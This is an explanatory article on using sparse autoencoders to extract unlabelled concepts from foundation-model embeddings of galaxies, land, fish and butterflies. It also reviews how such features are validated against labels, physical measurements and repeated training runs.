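# Finding scientific concepts in foundation-model embeddings that human labels do not name, and testing them against physical measurements

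## Embeddings, taxonomies and sparse features

Scientists sort millions of objects, such as galaxies, patches of land or cells, into fixed classes. Neural networks trained on the same objects represent each one as a long list of numbers, called an embedding, which may encode patterns that fit none of these classes. Researchers have begun to extract such patterns and check them against physical measurements, because a pattern can also come from the telescope, the training or chance in a long search.

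*Euclid Quick Data Release (Q1)* (Walmsley, Huertas-Company and colleagues, 2025) describes galaxies in the first data release from Euclid, a European space telescope. The descriptions rely on 9,976 volunteers from the Galaxy Zoo project, who made 2.9 million annotations of 114,000 galaxies. Each volunteer worked through a tree of questions, starting with whether the galaxy is smooth or featured. The answer determines the next question, so volunteers are not asked to count spiral arms on a smooth galaxy. This tree is a taxonomy because it fixes in advance what volunteers can record.

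The neural network Zoobot describes each of the same galaxies with several hundred numbers. In *Re-envisioning Euclid Galaxy Morphology*, Wu and Walmsley (2025) studied a version that uses 640 and broke those numbers down into simpler components. Some components picked out features the tree leaves out, including dust lanes, the dark bands across edge-on disc galaxies. Euclid should resolve the shapes of about 100 million galaxies, while all Galaxy Zoo projects of the past 15 years together covered at most two million. People will therefore never look at most of Euclid's galaxies, and more volunteers will not fill any gaps in the tree.

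### Embeddings and probes

Zoobot is a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. Most foundation models learn without task labels, for instance by filling in hidden parts of an image, but Zoobot learned from images labeled by volunteer votes. A companion paper on the survey's data pipeline, also titled *Euclid Quick Data Release (Q1)* (2025), reports that Zoobot has 22.5 million adjustable parameters and that its training set contains 820,000 images with over 100 million votes.

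An object's embedding is the list of numbers that such a model computes for it. The embedding is a point in a space of several hundred dimensions, where similar-looking galaxies tend to be near each other. A model trained on volunteers' answers can store information beyond those answers. Walmsley and colleagues searched for galaxies that Zoobot rated as featured but very unlikely to have spiral arms, and found systems in which several galaxies are merging at once. The volunteers had not been asked to mark these systems separately.

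Researchers usually extract a named property from an embedding by fitting a probe, a simple model that learns from labelled examples. For example, someone labels a few thousand galaxies as barred or unbarred, and the fitting procedure finds a weight for each number in the embedding so that the weighted sum is high for barred galaxies. The Euclid catalogue is also a set of probes, made by freezing the network and fitting a linear map from its embeddings to the answers in the tree.

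The standard score for a probe is the AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Suppose a probe gives three galaxies with bars scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, and two without bars scores of 0.4 and 0.0. There are six ways to pair a barred galaxy with an unbarred one, and the probe scores the barred galaxy higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

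A probe can only detect a concept that someone has already named, such as dust lanes. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (Beattie, Stevens et al., 2025) calls this kind of work confirmation and distinguishes it from discovery, where nobody can specify the target beforehand. The paper classes most established tools for interpreting vision models as confirmation. Probes and concept vectors need labelled samples of the concept, and classifiers need a labelled task. Feature visualisation starts from a neuron that someone has already chosen, and it produces synthetic images.

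Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026), in *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether individual dimensions can be interpreted in AlphaEarth, a model that gives every 10-metre pixel of land a 64-dimensional embedding. They used each dimension alone as a score for the classes in published maps, and counted a match when the AUROC reached 0.65 in either direction. The median dimension matched 12 of 20 groups of classes, including groups as different as water and cropland.

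Training does not prevent this mixing. A linear probe works equally well after any rotation of the embedding, because its weights can rotate too, so storing each property in its own number gives the model no advantage. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) assumes, as is common in this field, that an embedding is a sum of directions, one per concept, each multiplied by how strongly the concept is present. The concepts also far outnumber the dimensions, so they cannot each have their own axis. The sum can be deciphered only because any single object involves few concepts.

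### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to recover those directions from the embeddings alone, with no labels. It holds a dictionary of directions, usually many more than the embedding has numbers. An encoder computes a score for every direction in the dictionary. A sparsity rule then keeps the *k* highest scores and sets all others to zero, along with any negative ones. The scores that survive are the activations. Finally a decoder multiplies each active direction by its activation and adds the results up. Training adjusts all the weights so that this sum comes as close as possible to the original embedding. In symbols, for an embedding $x$,

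$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x-b)+c\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 .$$

Here $z$ holds the activations, the columns of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ are the dictionary's directions, $b$ and $c$ are learned offsets, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the reconstruction loss. Some versions replace the top-*k* rule with a penalty $\lambda\sum_i |z_i|$ added to the loss, which pushes small activations to zero without fixing how many remain nonzero.

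In a toy example, the embedding is (1.3, 1.6, 3.0), the dictionary has five directions and *k* = 2. For simplicity, the offsets are zero and the encoder scores each direction by its dot product with the embedding, whereas a real encoder learns its own weights.

| Direction | Components | Score | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0, 0) | 1.30 | 0 |
| B | (0, 1, 0) | 1.60 | 0 |
| C | (0, 0, 1) | 3.00 | 3.00 |
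| D | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 2.06 | 2.06 |
| E | (0, −0.6, 0.8) | 1.44 | 0 |

The decoder adds 3.00 times C to 2.06 times D and gets (1.236, 1.648, 3.0). The loss is 0.064² + 0.048², or 0.0064. Without D in the dictionary, the rule would have kept B and C, and the loss would have been 1.69. If many embeddings in the data combine the first two numbers in about the proportion found in D, training can lower the loss by turning some direction towards D. The toy example also shows the mixing again, since B and D both raise the second number and E lowers it, so nobody can tell from that number alone which of them is present.

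Switching D off is an ablation, the removal of a component to measure what changes. This gives a reconstruction of (0, 0, 3.0) and raises the loss to 4.25. If a classifier using the reconstruction then stopped predicting a dust lane, that would show that its output had depended on D, but not that the galaxy has a dust lane.

With five directions in three dimensions, the same embedding can have more than one code. The embedding (0, 0, 0.8) equals 0.8 of C, but it also equals 0.6 of B plus 1.0 of E, and a rule that allows two active directions permits both. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg rule this out by requiring, in effect, that no set of 2*k* directions in the dictionary be linearly dependent, or nearly so. Two different codes with *k* active directions then cannot produce the same embedding. The toy example cannot meet this condition, because any four vectors in three dimensions are dependent.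 Zoobot's embeddings have 640 numbers, and Wu and Walmsley allowed 64 active directions, so a dictionary could meet it, since 128 vectors can be independent in 640 dimensions. Meeting the condition does not show that a trained dictionary is the right one, and training from a different random start can give a different dictionary.

Older methods that don't use labels have other constraints. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the embeddings vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to it, and so on. No linear autoencoder with the same number of components reconstructs the embeddings better. But because the directions must be at right angles, PCA can find only as many as there are dimensions. In the toy example it would return three, which could not include both C and E because they point in similar directions. Nearly every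 object also has some amount of every component, so a component rarely isolates a group of objects. Clustering with *k*-means instead assigns each object to the one group whose centre is nearest. An edge-on galaxy with a dust lane and a blue companion therefore goes into a single group, whereas a sparse autoencoder can mark all three properties at once.

Training produces a numbered list of unnamed features. A researcher or a language model then looks at the objects on which a feature is most active and proposes a concept, which can easily be wrong. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), a study of language models, describes a feature labeled "mentions of living rooms" that tracked an English phrase rather than the concept. It detected the phrase in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99, but the AUROC was 0.64 on French translations of the test sentences,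 and the feature did not respond to the French phrase at all.

### Outside the taxonomy, new to science, physically real

Saying that a network "found something the labels miss" could mean that the feature matches no class in a particular scheme, that science has no record of the pattern, or that the pattern belongs to the objects themselves. These three claims need different evidence, and any of them can be true while the others are false.

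Dust lanes are real and fall outside the Galaxy Zoo tree, but astronomers knew about them long before Zoobot. Dichroic ghosts are spots of light produced by reflections inside the telescope. The Euclid catalogue has a class for them, so a feature that tracks ghosts is within the taxonomy even though it does not correspond to a property of any galaxy.

A pattern can also be worthless even if it is unlabelled and previously unrecorded. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that responded mainly to punctuation and separated human from ChatGPT text with an AUROC of 0.82. In that dataset, the machine-written texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. No label covered this difference and nobody seems to have noticed it before, but it is an artefact of how someone assembled the files and has no bearing on how people or machines write.

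A discovery can also be a new relation involving a familiar concept. For example, everyone understands surprise, but a researcher may learn only from the data that surprise in a headline predicts clicks.

Even showing that a feature lies outside a taxonomy takes some care. Wu and Walmsley tried to predict each feature's activation from all the Galaxy Zoo answers together. A feature that the answers predict badly may be novel, but Wu and Walmsley point out that it may also be a mix of unrelated properties, which no set of answers would predict well.

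Nuisance variables make it harder to show that a concept is physically real. These are quantities that vary with the supposed concept and could explain the feature instead. For example, distant galaxies look smaller on the sky and show less detail, so a feature that appears to mark smooth galaxies might instead mark distant ones. Walmsley and colleagues state that their catalogue does not correct for distance or apparent size.

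### Known and unknown concepts

Sparse autoencoders became popular through research on language models, which also produced their worst results. Kantamneni and colleagues used 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, to compare ordinary probes on a model's internal activations with probes that could use only sparse autoencoder features. They repeated the comparison with little training data, imbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test texts unlike the training texts, all conditions in which clean features ought to help. On average the features did not help in any of them, and under normal conditions the sparse autoencoder probes did better on only 2.2 per cent of the datasets. That share rose to 19.6 per cent when these probes could use feature activations from the whole text instead of only its last token, but fell to 8.7 per cent once the ordinary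 probes could use the whole text too.

*AxBench* (2025), a benchmark built on 500 concepts, found a similar result for steering, which means pushing a model's output towards a chosen concept. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than turning up the matching sparse feature. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, found that sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes at spotting harmful intent in users' prompts, and gave sparse-autoencoder research lower priority.

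In *Position*, which first circulated in 2025, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) offer a way to reconcile these results with the continued enthusiasm for sparse autoencoders. They observe that in every comparison sparse autoencoders lost, researchers had already chosen the concept to detect, such as basketball players, whereas the methods did well when the task was to find the concepts, such as which properties of a headline predict clicks or what a language model represents while it composes a rhyme. They explain the losses by noting that the features come from a lossy reconstruction of the model's numbers, so a detector built on them starts with less information than one built on the numbers themselves. But a probe cannot produce a list of candidate concepts that nobody has named, and a sparse autoencoder's dictionary is such a list. Errors also matter less in a search. A feature that misses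 a third of the headlines on its topic is a poor detector, but it may still help someone notice the topic, and that person can then label headlines directly and test the idea without the feature.

The argument shows that poor benchmark results do not rule out use in discovery, but it is weaker as evidence that such use succeeds. Peng and colleagues describe successes with text, where a language model can read the top examples, name the concept and then label new texts for it. Benson and colleagues note that no established procedure of this kind exists for satellite pixels, which have to be interpreted using maps of what is on the ground. In the position paper, "unknown" means only that the researcher could not have specified the answer beforehand, and the concept may be well understood once found.

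The weakness on known concepts may also be smaller than it looked. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) improved how features are chosen and labelled for the *AxBench* steering task, and came close to the benchmark's fine-tuning reference. But they used labels to select the features, so the result helps someone who already knows the concept.

The method is harder to check on unknown concepts because there are no labels to compare the results with. Researchers can count a feature's errors for a known concept such as basketball players, but when nobody has described the pattern, a good feature and a spurious one can look alike, even if the reconstruction loss is low. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used synthetic data in which every true feature was known. Three of the four designs tested recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true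 features while explaining about 71 per cent of the variance. With real data, researchers would have had only the variance figure, which would have looked acceptable.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg prove that, if their assumption about embeddings holds and *k* is well chosen, a dictionary too small to hold every concept still recovers genuine ones, starting with the most common in the training data. Rare concepts, which Wu and Walmsley hope to find among the galaxies of upcoming surveys, would therefore come last.

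A method for finding unnamed concepts can be tested on named ones by withholding their labels. Beattie and colleagues train without labels, then check whether the features match concepts that experts had already named. They present this as a test of the method and leave the discovery of unknown phenomena to future work. Success on this test may not carry over to subtle concepts, because the concepts that people named long ago may be the visually obvious ones.

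The alternative is to treat a feature as a guess and test it separately. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) does this in economics, using a sparse autoencoder to generate hypotheses and formal statistics to evaluate them. Such a test needs a null, a comparison in which the claimed relation is absent by construction. Wu and Walmsley, for example, match each feature to whichever of 46 Galaxy Zoo answers it correlates with best, and the best of 46 correlations is above zero even for a feature made of random numbers. They estimate this chance level as $\sqrt{2\log(2c)/(n-1)}$ for $n$ galaxies and $c$ answers, which is 0.06 for their 2,378 galaxies (the 0.041 they print is what a base-10 logarithm gives). Their 64 most frequently active features average about 0.30, so chance does not explain the match. But a null made of random numbers rules out only chance, and a feature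 that tracks distance or telescope ghosts would pass it easily. Benson and colleagues add a stricter comparison, a sparse autoencoder whose directions stay random while only its encoder learns.

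## Fish anatomy and galaxy shapes found without labels

Beattie and colleagues began their test of withheld labels with ADE20K, a collection of photographs in which annotators have marked walls, people, toilets and other things, using 151 classes. The embeddings came from DINOv3, an image model trained without labels. It divides each image into 256 patches and computes an embedding for each patch, so a feature can also show where something is in the image. The team trained sparse autoencoders with 16,384 features on 100 million patches from a different collection, ImageNet, then scored them using the ADE20K labels.

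For each class, they looked for the single feature that best separated its patches from all others. The main score was average precision, which is calculated by ranking all patches from highest to lowest activation of the feature. At each patch that belongs to the class, one takes the share of patches up to that point that also belong to it, and the score is the mean of these shares. If the class has only three patches, ranked 1, 3 and 6, the shares are 1, 2/3 and 1/2, and the score is 0.72. A class counted as recovered if its best feature scored at least 0.3.

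| Method | Active features per patch | Variance left unexplained | Classes recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| *k*-means | 1 | 62% | 2.6% |
| PCA | 256 | 35% | 7.9% |
| Semi-NMF | 256 | 36% | 7.9% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 379 | 21% | 26.4% |
| Matryoshka | 6.5 | 70% | 40.5% |
| Matryoshka with top-*k* | 64 | 27% | 57.6% |
| Same, on Perception Encoder | 128 | 15% | 9.2% |

Semi-NMF is a relative of PCA in which activations cannot be negative. A Matryoshka autoencoder must reconstruct each embedding several times, each time using a different number of features counted from the start of the dictionary. This pushes general concepts into the early features and makes the dictionary less likely to split a broad concept into many narrow ones.

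The older methods did badly. For example, the *k*-means cluster that best matched "person" responded to roads. The comparison with PCA is slightly uneven, because each class could be matched against only 256 PCA components but 16,384 sparse features. The number of candidates cannot fully explain the gap, since *k*-means also had 16,384 clusters and recovered the fewest classes. However, average precision penalises clusters that hold only a small part of their class.

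How well a dictionary reconstructed the embeddings was a poor guide to how many classes it recovered. The plain Matryoshka design left 70 per cent of the variance unexplained but recovered far more classes than the ordinary sparse autoencoder. The dictionary trained on Perception Encoder, an image model that learned by matching pictures to text, had the best reconstruction of all but recovered only about 14 classes (last row of the table). Beattie and colleagues suspect that models trained without text are easier to decompose. Two models are too few to establish that, but the gap shows that a concept can fail to appear because of the foundation model and not the sparse autoencoder.

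The search also relied a little on the labels. The team trained dictionaries with many settings, kept the one whose features best predicted the labels of ADE20K's training images, and then reported scores on other images. Someone looking for unknown concepts would have no such labels and would need another way to choose the settings.

### Fish and butterflies

FishVista is a collection of fish photographs with labels for ten body parts, including the head, the eye and the dorsal fin. The team trained a new dictionary on 56,300 images and scored it on 4,600 others. Seven of the ten parts passed the threshold, with a mean average precision of 0.54. The team reports no PCA or *k*-means results for the fish, so it is unclear how well these older methods would have done.

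Recovery was more reliable for parts that cover more patches. This agrees with Peng, Kleinberg and Garg's theorem that common concepts come first, but the score, average precision, also tends to be higher for common parts even when the ranking is random. A random ranking's average precision is about equal to the part's share of all patches, so the baseline is 0.2 for a part that covers a fifth of the patches and 0.01 for one that covers a hundredth.

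Both tests measure how many known concepts the features recover, but not how many of the features are concepts, which matters more to someone hoping for a discovery. On ADE20K, about 87 classes matched a feature, so at most about 87 of the 16,384 features correspond to a labeled class. The rest could be textures, fragments of objects, unnamed concepts or noise, and the labels provide no way to distinguish them.

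Beattie and colleagues addressed part of this problem in butterflies by narrowing the dictionary to a shortlist of features. They studied *Heliconius erato* and *Heliconius melpomene*, two species that have evolved almost identical wings and that specialists tell apart by small details. They trained dictionaries on 24,800 butterfly images and ranked the features by how well their activations separated the species, using $2\,|\mathrm{AUROC}-0.5|$, which is 0 at chance and 1 for perfect separation. The ranking needs species labels but no list of traits. A co-author who studies wing patterns then examined the five highest-ranked features for each of three pairs of lookalike subspecies.

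In every pair, the top feature matched a known diagnostic trait, such as the hindwing fringe or the position of the red patch on the forewing. Of the five features for each pair, three to five matched such a trait. For one feature, the specimen labelled *melpomene* with the highest activation was actually an *erato*.

This is encouraging, though the judge belonged to the team and knew which traits to expect. The features that matched no known trait could include a discovery, but they could also reflect a difference in how collectors mounted or photographed the two species, which would raise a feature's ranking just as much.

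### Rare galaxy classes from clustering

Astronomers searched Zoobot's embeddings for unnamed classes before anyone applied sparse autoencoders to them. In *Rare Galaxy Classes Identified In Foundation Model Representations*, Walmsley and Scaife (2023) studied 632,000 galaxies from the DESI Legacy Surveys, a set of ground-based sky images. They retrained Zoobot to use embeddings of only 128 numbers, compressed each embedding to five numbers, and searched for small, dense groups.

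One group in the embeddings held galaxies with a strong bar and irregular, clumpy spiral arms. Volunteers had answered questions about bars and arms, but none about whether the arms were clumpy. Another group, also without a label, stood out because of a software fault. It held spirals that the survey's software had "shredded", recording each galaxy as several separate objects.

Walmsley and Scaife also showed that the embeddings contain information the labels do not. They had removed images spoiled by telescope problems because a first search mostly returned clusters of them. When they put these images back, the clusters sorted them by appearance. The Galaxy Zoo tree has a single answer for artefacts and no follow-up question about their kind, so Zoobot did not need to distinguish between kinds to predict the labels.

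Clustering was limited as a general method because more than 95 per cent of the galaxies could not be confidently placed in any cluster. Walmsley and Scaife also chose some settings by eye, using five dimensions partly because the clusters looked less persuasive in fifteen. Where galaxy shapes vary continuously, a graded activation describes them better than membership of a group.

### The Euclid features

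Wu and Walmsley applied sparse autoencoders to two embeddings of Euclid images, one from Zoobot and one of 384 numbers from a masked autoencoder, a network that learns by filling in hidden parts of an image. They trained the masked autoencoder on three million images with 90 per cent of each hidden. It restored most galaxies almost perfectly, while an informal survey of colleagues suggested that professional astronomers could not correctly describe the same masked images.

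For each embedding they trained a Matryoshka autoencoder with groups of 64, 64, 128 and so on up to 1,024 features. They then gave every feature an alignment score, its correlation with the Galaxy Zoo answer that fits it best,

$$a_j = \max_{c}\,\bigl|\rho(z_j, v_c)\bigr| ,$$

where $z_j$ is the activation of feature $j$ across the galaxies, $v_c$ is the share of votes for answer $c$, and $\rho$ is the Spearman correlation, which compares the order of two sets of values and ignores their sizes. A negative correlation counts as much as a positive one. For PCA they averaged the score over the components that explain the most variance, and for the sparse autoencoder over the features that are active most often.

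| Features | Zoobot | Masked autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| PCA, top 5 | 0.618 | 0.455 |
| Sparse autoencoder, top 5 | 0.402 | 0.589 |
| PCA, top 64 | 0.176 | 0.434 |
| Sparse autoencoder, top 64 | 0.296 | 0.523 |
| Random numbers | 0.06 | 0.01 |

(The last row is the chance level from the formula given earlier.)

On Zoobot's embeddings, PCA components match the tree better than sparse features do when the first five are compared, but worse when 64 are compared. The first PCA component has a correlation of about 0.87 with the tree's opening question, whether the galaxy is smooth or featured. After roughly 30 components, PCA components no longer match the tree. Leaving out the opening question lowers most scores slightly and keeps the order the same. Scores have a standard deviation of about 0.13 in both 64-feature groups, so many PCA components score higher than many sparse features. The gap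 between the two averages is still about five standard errors if the features are treated as independent. However, this result comes from one trained dictionary per embedding, and Wu and Walmsley do not report whether a second training run gives the same features.

The masked autoencoder's sparse features have the higher alignment scores, which is surprising for a network trained without labels. But most of the answers its features matched were the tree's categories for image problems, and the features responded mainly to saturated stars, ghosts and similar faults. Wu and Walmsley suspect that such faults take up much of the embedding because they are varied and cover many pixels, so a network trained to restore images has to encode them. A high alignment score can therefore come from a feature that detects imaging faults.

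The higher scores in the table cannot support the claim that the masked autoencoder learned a broader set of features than Zoobot, although Raj takes them as a sign of this in *Re‑envisioning Galaxy Morphology with Sparse Autoencoders*, a summary for students. In a blog post about Wu and Walmsley's work, Wu warns against comparing the two embeddings because Zoobot's set contains about 380,000 well-resolved galaxies, while the masked autoencoder's contains over three million images of galaxies, stars and artefacts.

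The blog post describes the five most active sparse features for Zoobot. Four correspond to two-armed spirals, ringed galaxies, spheroidal galaxies and ellipticals. The fifth responds to tidal features (streams and tails drawn out by gravity), clumps and companions. Wu calls it the least pure of the five, but notes that all three can be signs of galaxies interacting or merging. The pictures alone are not enough to tell whether the feature mixes three separate things or represents one concept with three appearances.

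Besides the dust lanes, the features outside the Euclid tree include elliptical galaxies with bluer companions. These features are the best evidence that the method can find concepts the labels don't name, but they were not found using the alignment score. The score measures resemblance to the existing scheme, so a high value can suggest that a feature is coherent but not that it is new. Low values are ambiguous. Wu and Walmsley infer from them that the later PCA components are noise, but allow that low-scoring sparse autoencoder features may be discoveries. The difference is justified because someone looked at the galaxies that most strongly activated a feature and recognised a dust lane.

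The Euclid tree has no answer for dust lanes, but volunteers had labelled them in an earlier project. *Galaxy Zoo 2* (2013) included "dust lane" among its answers for odd features. Volunteers could pick only one, so they usually recorded a merging galaxy with a dust lane as a merger. According to *The frequency of dust lanes in edge-on spiral galaxies* (2019), many volunteers did not think dust lanes were odd and so never reached that answer. Before training on Euclid images, Zoobot had learned from about a million annotated galaxies from four other telescopes. Wu and Walmsley do not list which answers that earlier training included. If dust lanes were among them, Zoobot had already learned from human labels for the feature.

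### Features that match no label

In their other check, Wu and Walmsley used linear regression to predict each feature from the votes for all the answers at once. They measured $R^2$, the share of the feature's variance that the votes account for. On Zoobot's embeddings, the votes predicted features in the early Matryoshka groups better than those in the later ones. On the masked autoencoder's embeddings, they predicted features moderately well across all groups, probably because the votes include artefact categories.

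This check catches some features that the alignment score would wrongly mark as new. A feature equal to the sum of several answers may correlate only weakly with each one, but the regression would predict it fully. The regression would not fully predict a feature that is active only when two answers hold at once, such as a bar and exactly two arms, because a weighted sum cannot represent that combination. Part of the feature would look unexplained even though the volunteers recorded everything in it. A more flexible model fitted to the same votes could find these cases.

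A direction that reflects only noise also has a low $R^2$. If the autoencoder learned a direction from accidents in its training data, that direction will match no answer, but the galaxies that activate it most strongly may still look alike to a person searching for a resemblance. Retraining the autoencoder, or examining galaxies that were not used to name the feature, would expose many such directions.

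A rare feature also gets a lower alignment score, even if it matches a known class perfectly. Suppose a feature is active on exactly the 1 per cent of galaxies with the highest vote share for some answer. Its AUROC for picking out those galaxies is 1, but its rank correlation with the vote share is only about 0.17, because the feature is zero for the other 99 per cent while their vote shares still differ. An on-off feature active on a fraction $p$ of galaxies can reach a rank correlation of at most about $\sqrt{3p(1-p)}$. In the last Matryoshka group on Zoobot's embeddings, the scores average near 0.1, and some of those features may be rare versions of familiar classes.

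Physical measurements could separate several of these possibilities, but the paper compares features only with Galaxy Zoo votes, not with distance, colour, stellar mass, star formation, dust content or spectra. Much of this information existed. *Euclid* (2026), a study of galaxies in clusters, takes brightness at many wavelengths and fitted light profiles from the same data release, and also uses distances estimated from brightness in different colours.

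Researchers could test the dust-lane feature by comparing edge-on discs of similar mass and distance. Those with high activation should be redder, since dust absorbs blue light more strongly than red, and researchers could register that prediction before checking the colours. Matching the galaxies by distance is important because an inactive dust-lane feature may mean only that a galaxy is far away. *Galaxy Zoo* (2011), a study of dust and gas in early-type galaxies, started from about 19,000 galaxies that at least one volunteer had flagged for dust, and a specialist inspected each one again. The team then dropped the more distant galaxies because dust had become too hard to see in them.

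The ellipticals and their bluer companions may not be physical pairs, because two galaxies that appear side by side can be at very different distances. If they are not, the feature would describe a pattern in images rather than a kind of galaxy system. Measuring the distance to both galaxies in each pair would show how often they only appear close together.

### Features tied to a physical quantity

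Earlier in 2025, one of the two astronomers had trained a network to learn features tied to a physical measurement. Wu (2025), in *Insights on Galaxy Evolution from Interpretable Sparse Feature Networks*, modified an ordinary image network to keep only the four most active of its 512 features for each galaxy and used their weighted sum to predict a measured quantity. The network learns the features as it learns to make this prediction, without a separate autoencoder.

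One version predicts metallicity, here the ratio of oxygen to hydrogen in a galaxy's gas, which astronomers normally obtain from a spectrum. Wu used 117,223 galaxies from the Sloan Digital Sky Survey and held back a fifth of them for testing. Two features were enough to predict metallicity with a typical error of 0.087 dex, or a factor of about 1.22. An ordinary network had an error of 0.085 dex, and the galaxies' metallicities scatter by 0.207 dex. Using the first two principal components of an ordinary network's features gave an error of 0.175 dex.

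A second version predicts the strength of four spectral lines. Its four most common features peak in different parts of the diagram that astronomers use to tell star-forming galaxies from those with an active black hole at the centre. A simple linear classifier using only these four features separated the two types with 85 per cent accuracy, compared with 89 per cent for a highly tuned network.

In both versions, someone chose the physical quantity beforehand, so the method can find which aspects of a galaxy's appearance are associated with a known property, but it cannot discover a property that nobody thought to measure. Wu also tried to predict metallicity from the 512-number embedding of an earlier Zoobot. The best linear fit had an error of 0.183 dex, not much better than guessing the average for every galaxy. The same embedding explained only 25 and 11 per cent of the variance in his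 two metallicity features. A sparse autoencoder trained on that embedding would probably have missed them, because its features can only recombine information the embedding already contains.

The two metallicity features also show how a physical measurement can mislead. One is active on red, face-on galaxies with bright cores and raises the predicted metallicity. The other is active on blue, edge-on discs and lowers it. Viewing angle cannot change a galaxy's chemistry, but it can change the measured metallicity, because the Sloan survey collects light through a fibre that covers only part of the galaxy. The fibre takes in light from the outskirts of an edge-on disc, which are poorer in oxygen, but misses the outskirts of a face-on disc. Astronomers had described this bias in 2004, and Wu recognised it in his feature. Testing the feature on more galaxies from the same survey would not have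 revealed the bias, because their measured metallicities contain it too.

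## Which features return when training is repeated

The fibre bias came from the survey, but a feature can also come from training the sparse autoencoder. Training starts from random weights, which are set by a number called the seed. If a feature appears with one seed and not with another, it may be an accident of the starting weights. Researchers can check this by training several dictionaries on the same embeddings with different seeds and seeing which features return, as a study of neutrino events from the IceCube detector did with four seeds. Wu and Walmsley report only one dictionary for each embedding, so it is unknown whether their dust-lane feature would return.

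Most of the evidence comes from language models. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two dictionaries of 32,768 features on a layer of Pythia-160M, a small model. Both runs used the same eight billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in the same order and differed only in their starting weights. The two dictionaries shared 42 per cent of their features. Dictionaries of 131,000 features trained on a larger model, Llama 3 8B, shared 30 per cent. Among nine Pythia dictionaries, about 35 per cent of the features in any one had no counterpart in the other eight.

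Some of these orphans looked sensible. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and a written description of it predicted well where it would be active. Its nearest partner in the other dictionary responded to characters inside longer words. A feature can therefore have a clear description and still not return when training is repeated. An orphan may still be a real feature, since the second run may have failed to find it.

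### Comparing two dictionaries

These percentages depend on what counts as the same feature. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two directions that are the same, 0 for two at right angles and −1 for two opposite directions. In the toy dictionary of the first section, B and D have a similarity of 0.8.

Dictionaries have no fixed order, so feature 17 in one may correspond to feature 9,000 in the other. Paulo and Belrose find partners with the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs every feature with exactly one feature of the other dictionary and makes the total similarity as large as possible. Here is an invented case with three features in each dictionary:

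| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| A3 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.35 |

A1 and A2 are both most similar to B1, so matching each A feature to its most similar B feature would use B1 twice. Of the six possible one-to-one pairings, the best matches A1 with B1, A2 with B2 and A3 with B3, for a total similarity of 2.05. The next best totals 1.55. With a commonly used threshold of 0.7, A1 and A2 count as shared and A3 is an orphan.

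Paulo and Belrose apply a stricter rule. Each feature has encoder weights, which determine when it is active, and a decoder direction, which determines what it adds to the reconstruction. They match features once by encoder weights and once by decoder direction, and count a feature as shared only if it has the same partner in both matchings and both similarities are at least 0.7. Suppose the table above lists decoder similarities, and the encoder matching produces the same three pairs with similarities of 0.85, 0.60 and 0.20. Only A1 passes, because the other two encoder similarities are below 0.7.

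The encoder and decoder can agree on a partner for many features that fail the strict rule. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared dictionaries trained on small amounts of text with one trained on 500 million tokens. With five million tokens, the encoder and decoder chose the same partner for 66.6 per cent of features, but only 2.2 per cent passed the strict rule. With 50 million tokens, the figures were 83.5 and 28.9 per cent. The reconstructions were already close to those of the large run, so two dictionaries can produce similar reconstructions with mostly different features.

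Even the agreement on partners may overstate how reliably features return. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the feature has the same index number in both dictionaries. That would be very unlikely among thousands of features unless both runs began from the same random weights.

By contrast, requiring one-to-one pairs makes little difference. Paulo and Belrose got nearly the same shared features when several features could be matched to the same partner. The threshold of 0.7 is looser than it sounds, since it allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees. Two random directions almost never come that close in a space of several hundred dimensions, but they often would in the three dimensions of the toy example.

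### Directions and activations

An alternative to comparing feature directions is to run both dictionaries on the same objects and compare activations. If two features respond to the same 50 galaxies, they pick out the same thing, even if their directions differ. This comparison is often more relevant to science, because a cross-tabulation with a physical quantity uses only the activations.

Comparing features by direction and by activation can lead to opposite conclusions. *PhysSAE* (Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar, 2026) studied small networks trained to solve equations from physics, such as the heat equation. Three dictionaries of 512 features were trained from different seeds on a layer of 128 units. After one-to-one matching, directions from different seeds had an average similarity of 0.265 to 0.270, compared with 0.255 for two dictionaries of random numbers, so almost no features returned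 by this measure. Yet each feature had a counterpart in the other dictionaries whose activations correlated with its own at 0.81 to 0.86 on average. Patil and colleagues' explanation is that the layer's activity varies along only about three to five independent directions, so many different dictionaries can produce the same activations.

The high correlations between activations should also be compared with a random baseline, but Patil and colleagues give one only for the directions. The activations form smooth patterns over position and time, so the best match among 512 such patterns may be good even by chance. For the features that best tracked a physical quantity, the correlation between seeds was lower, from 0.48 to 0.81 depending on the equation.

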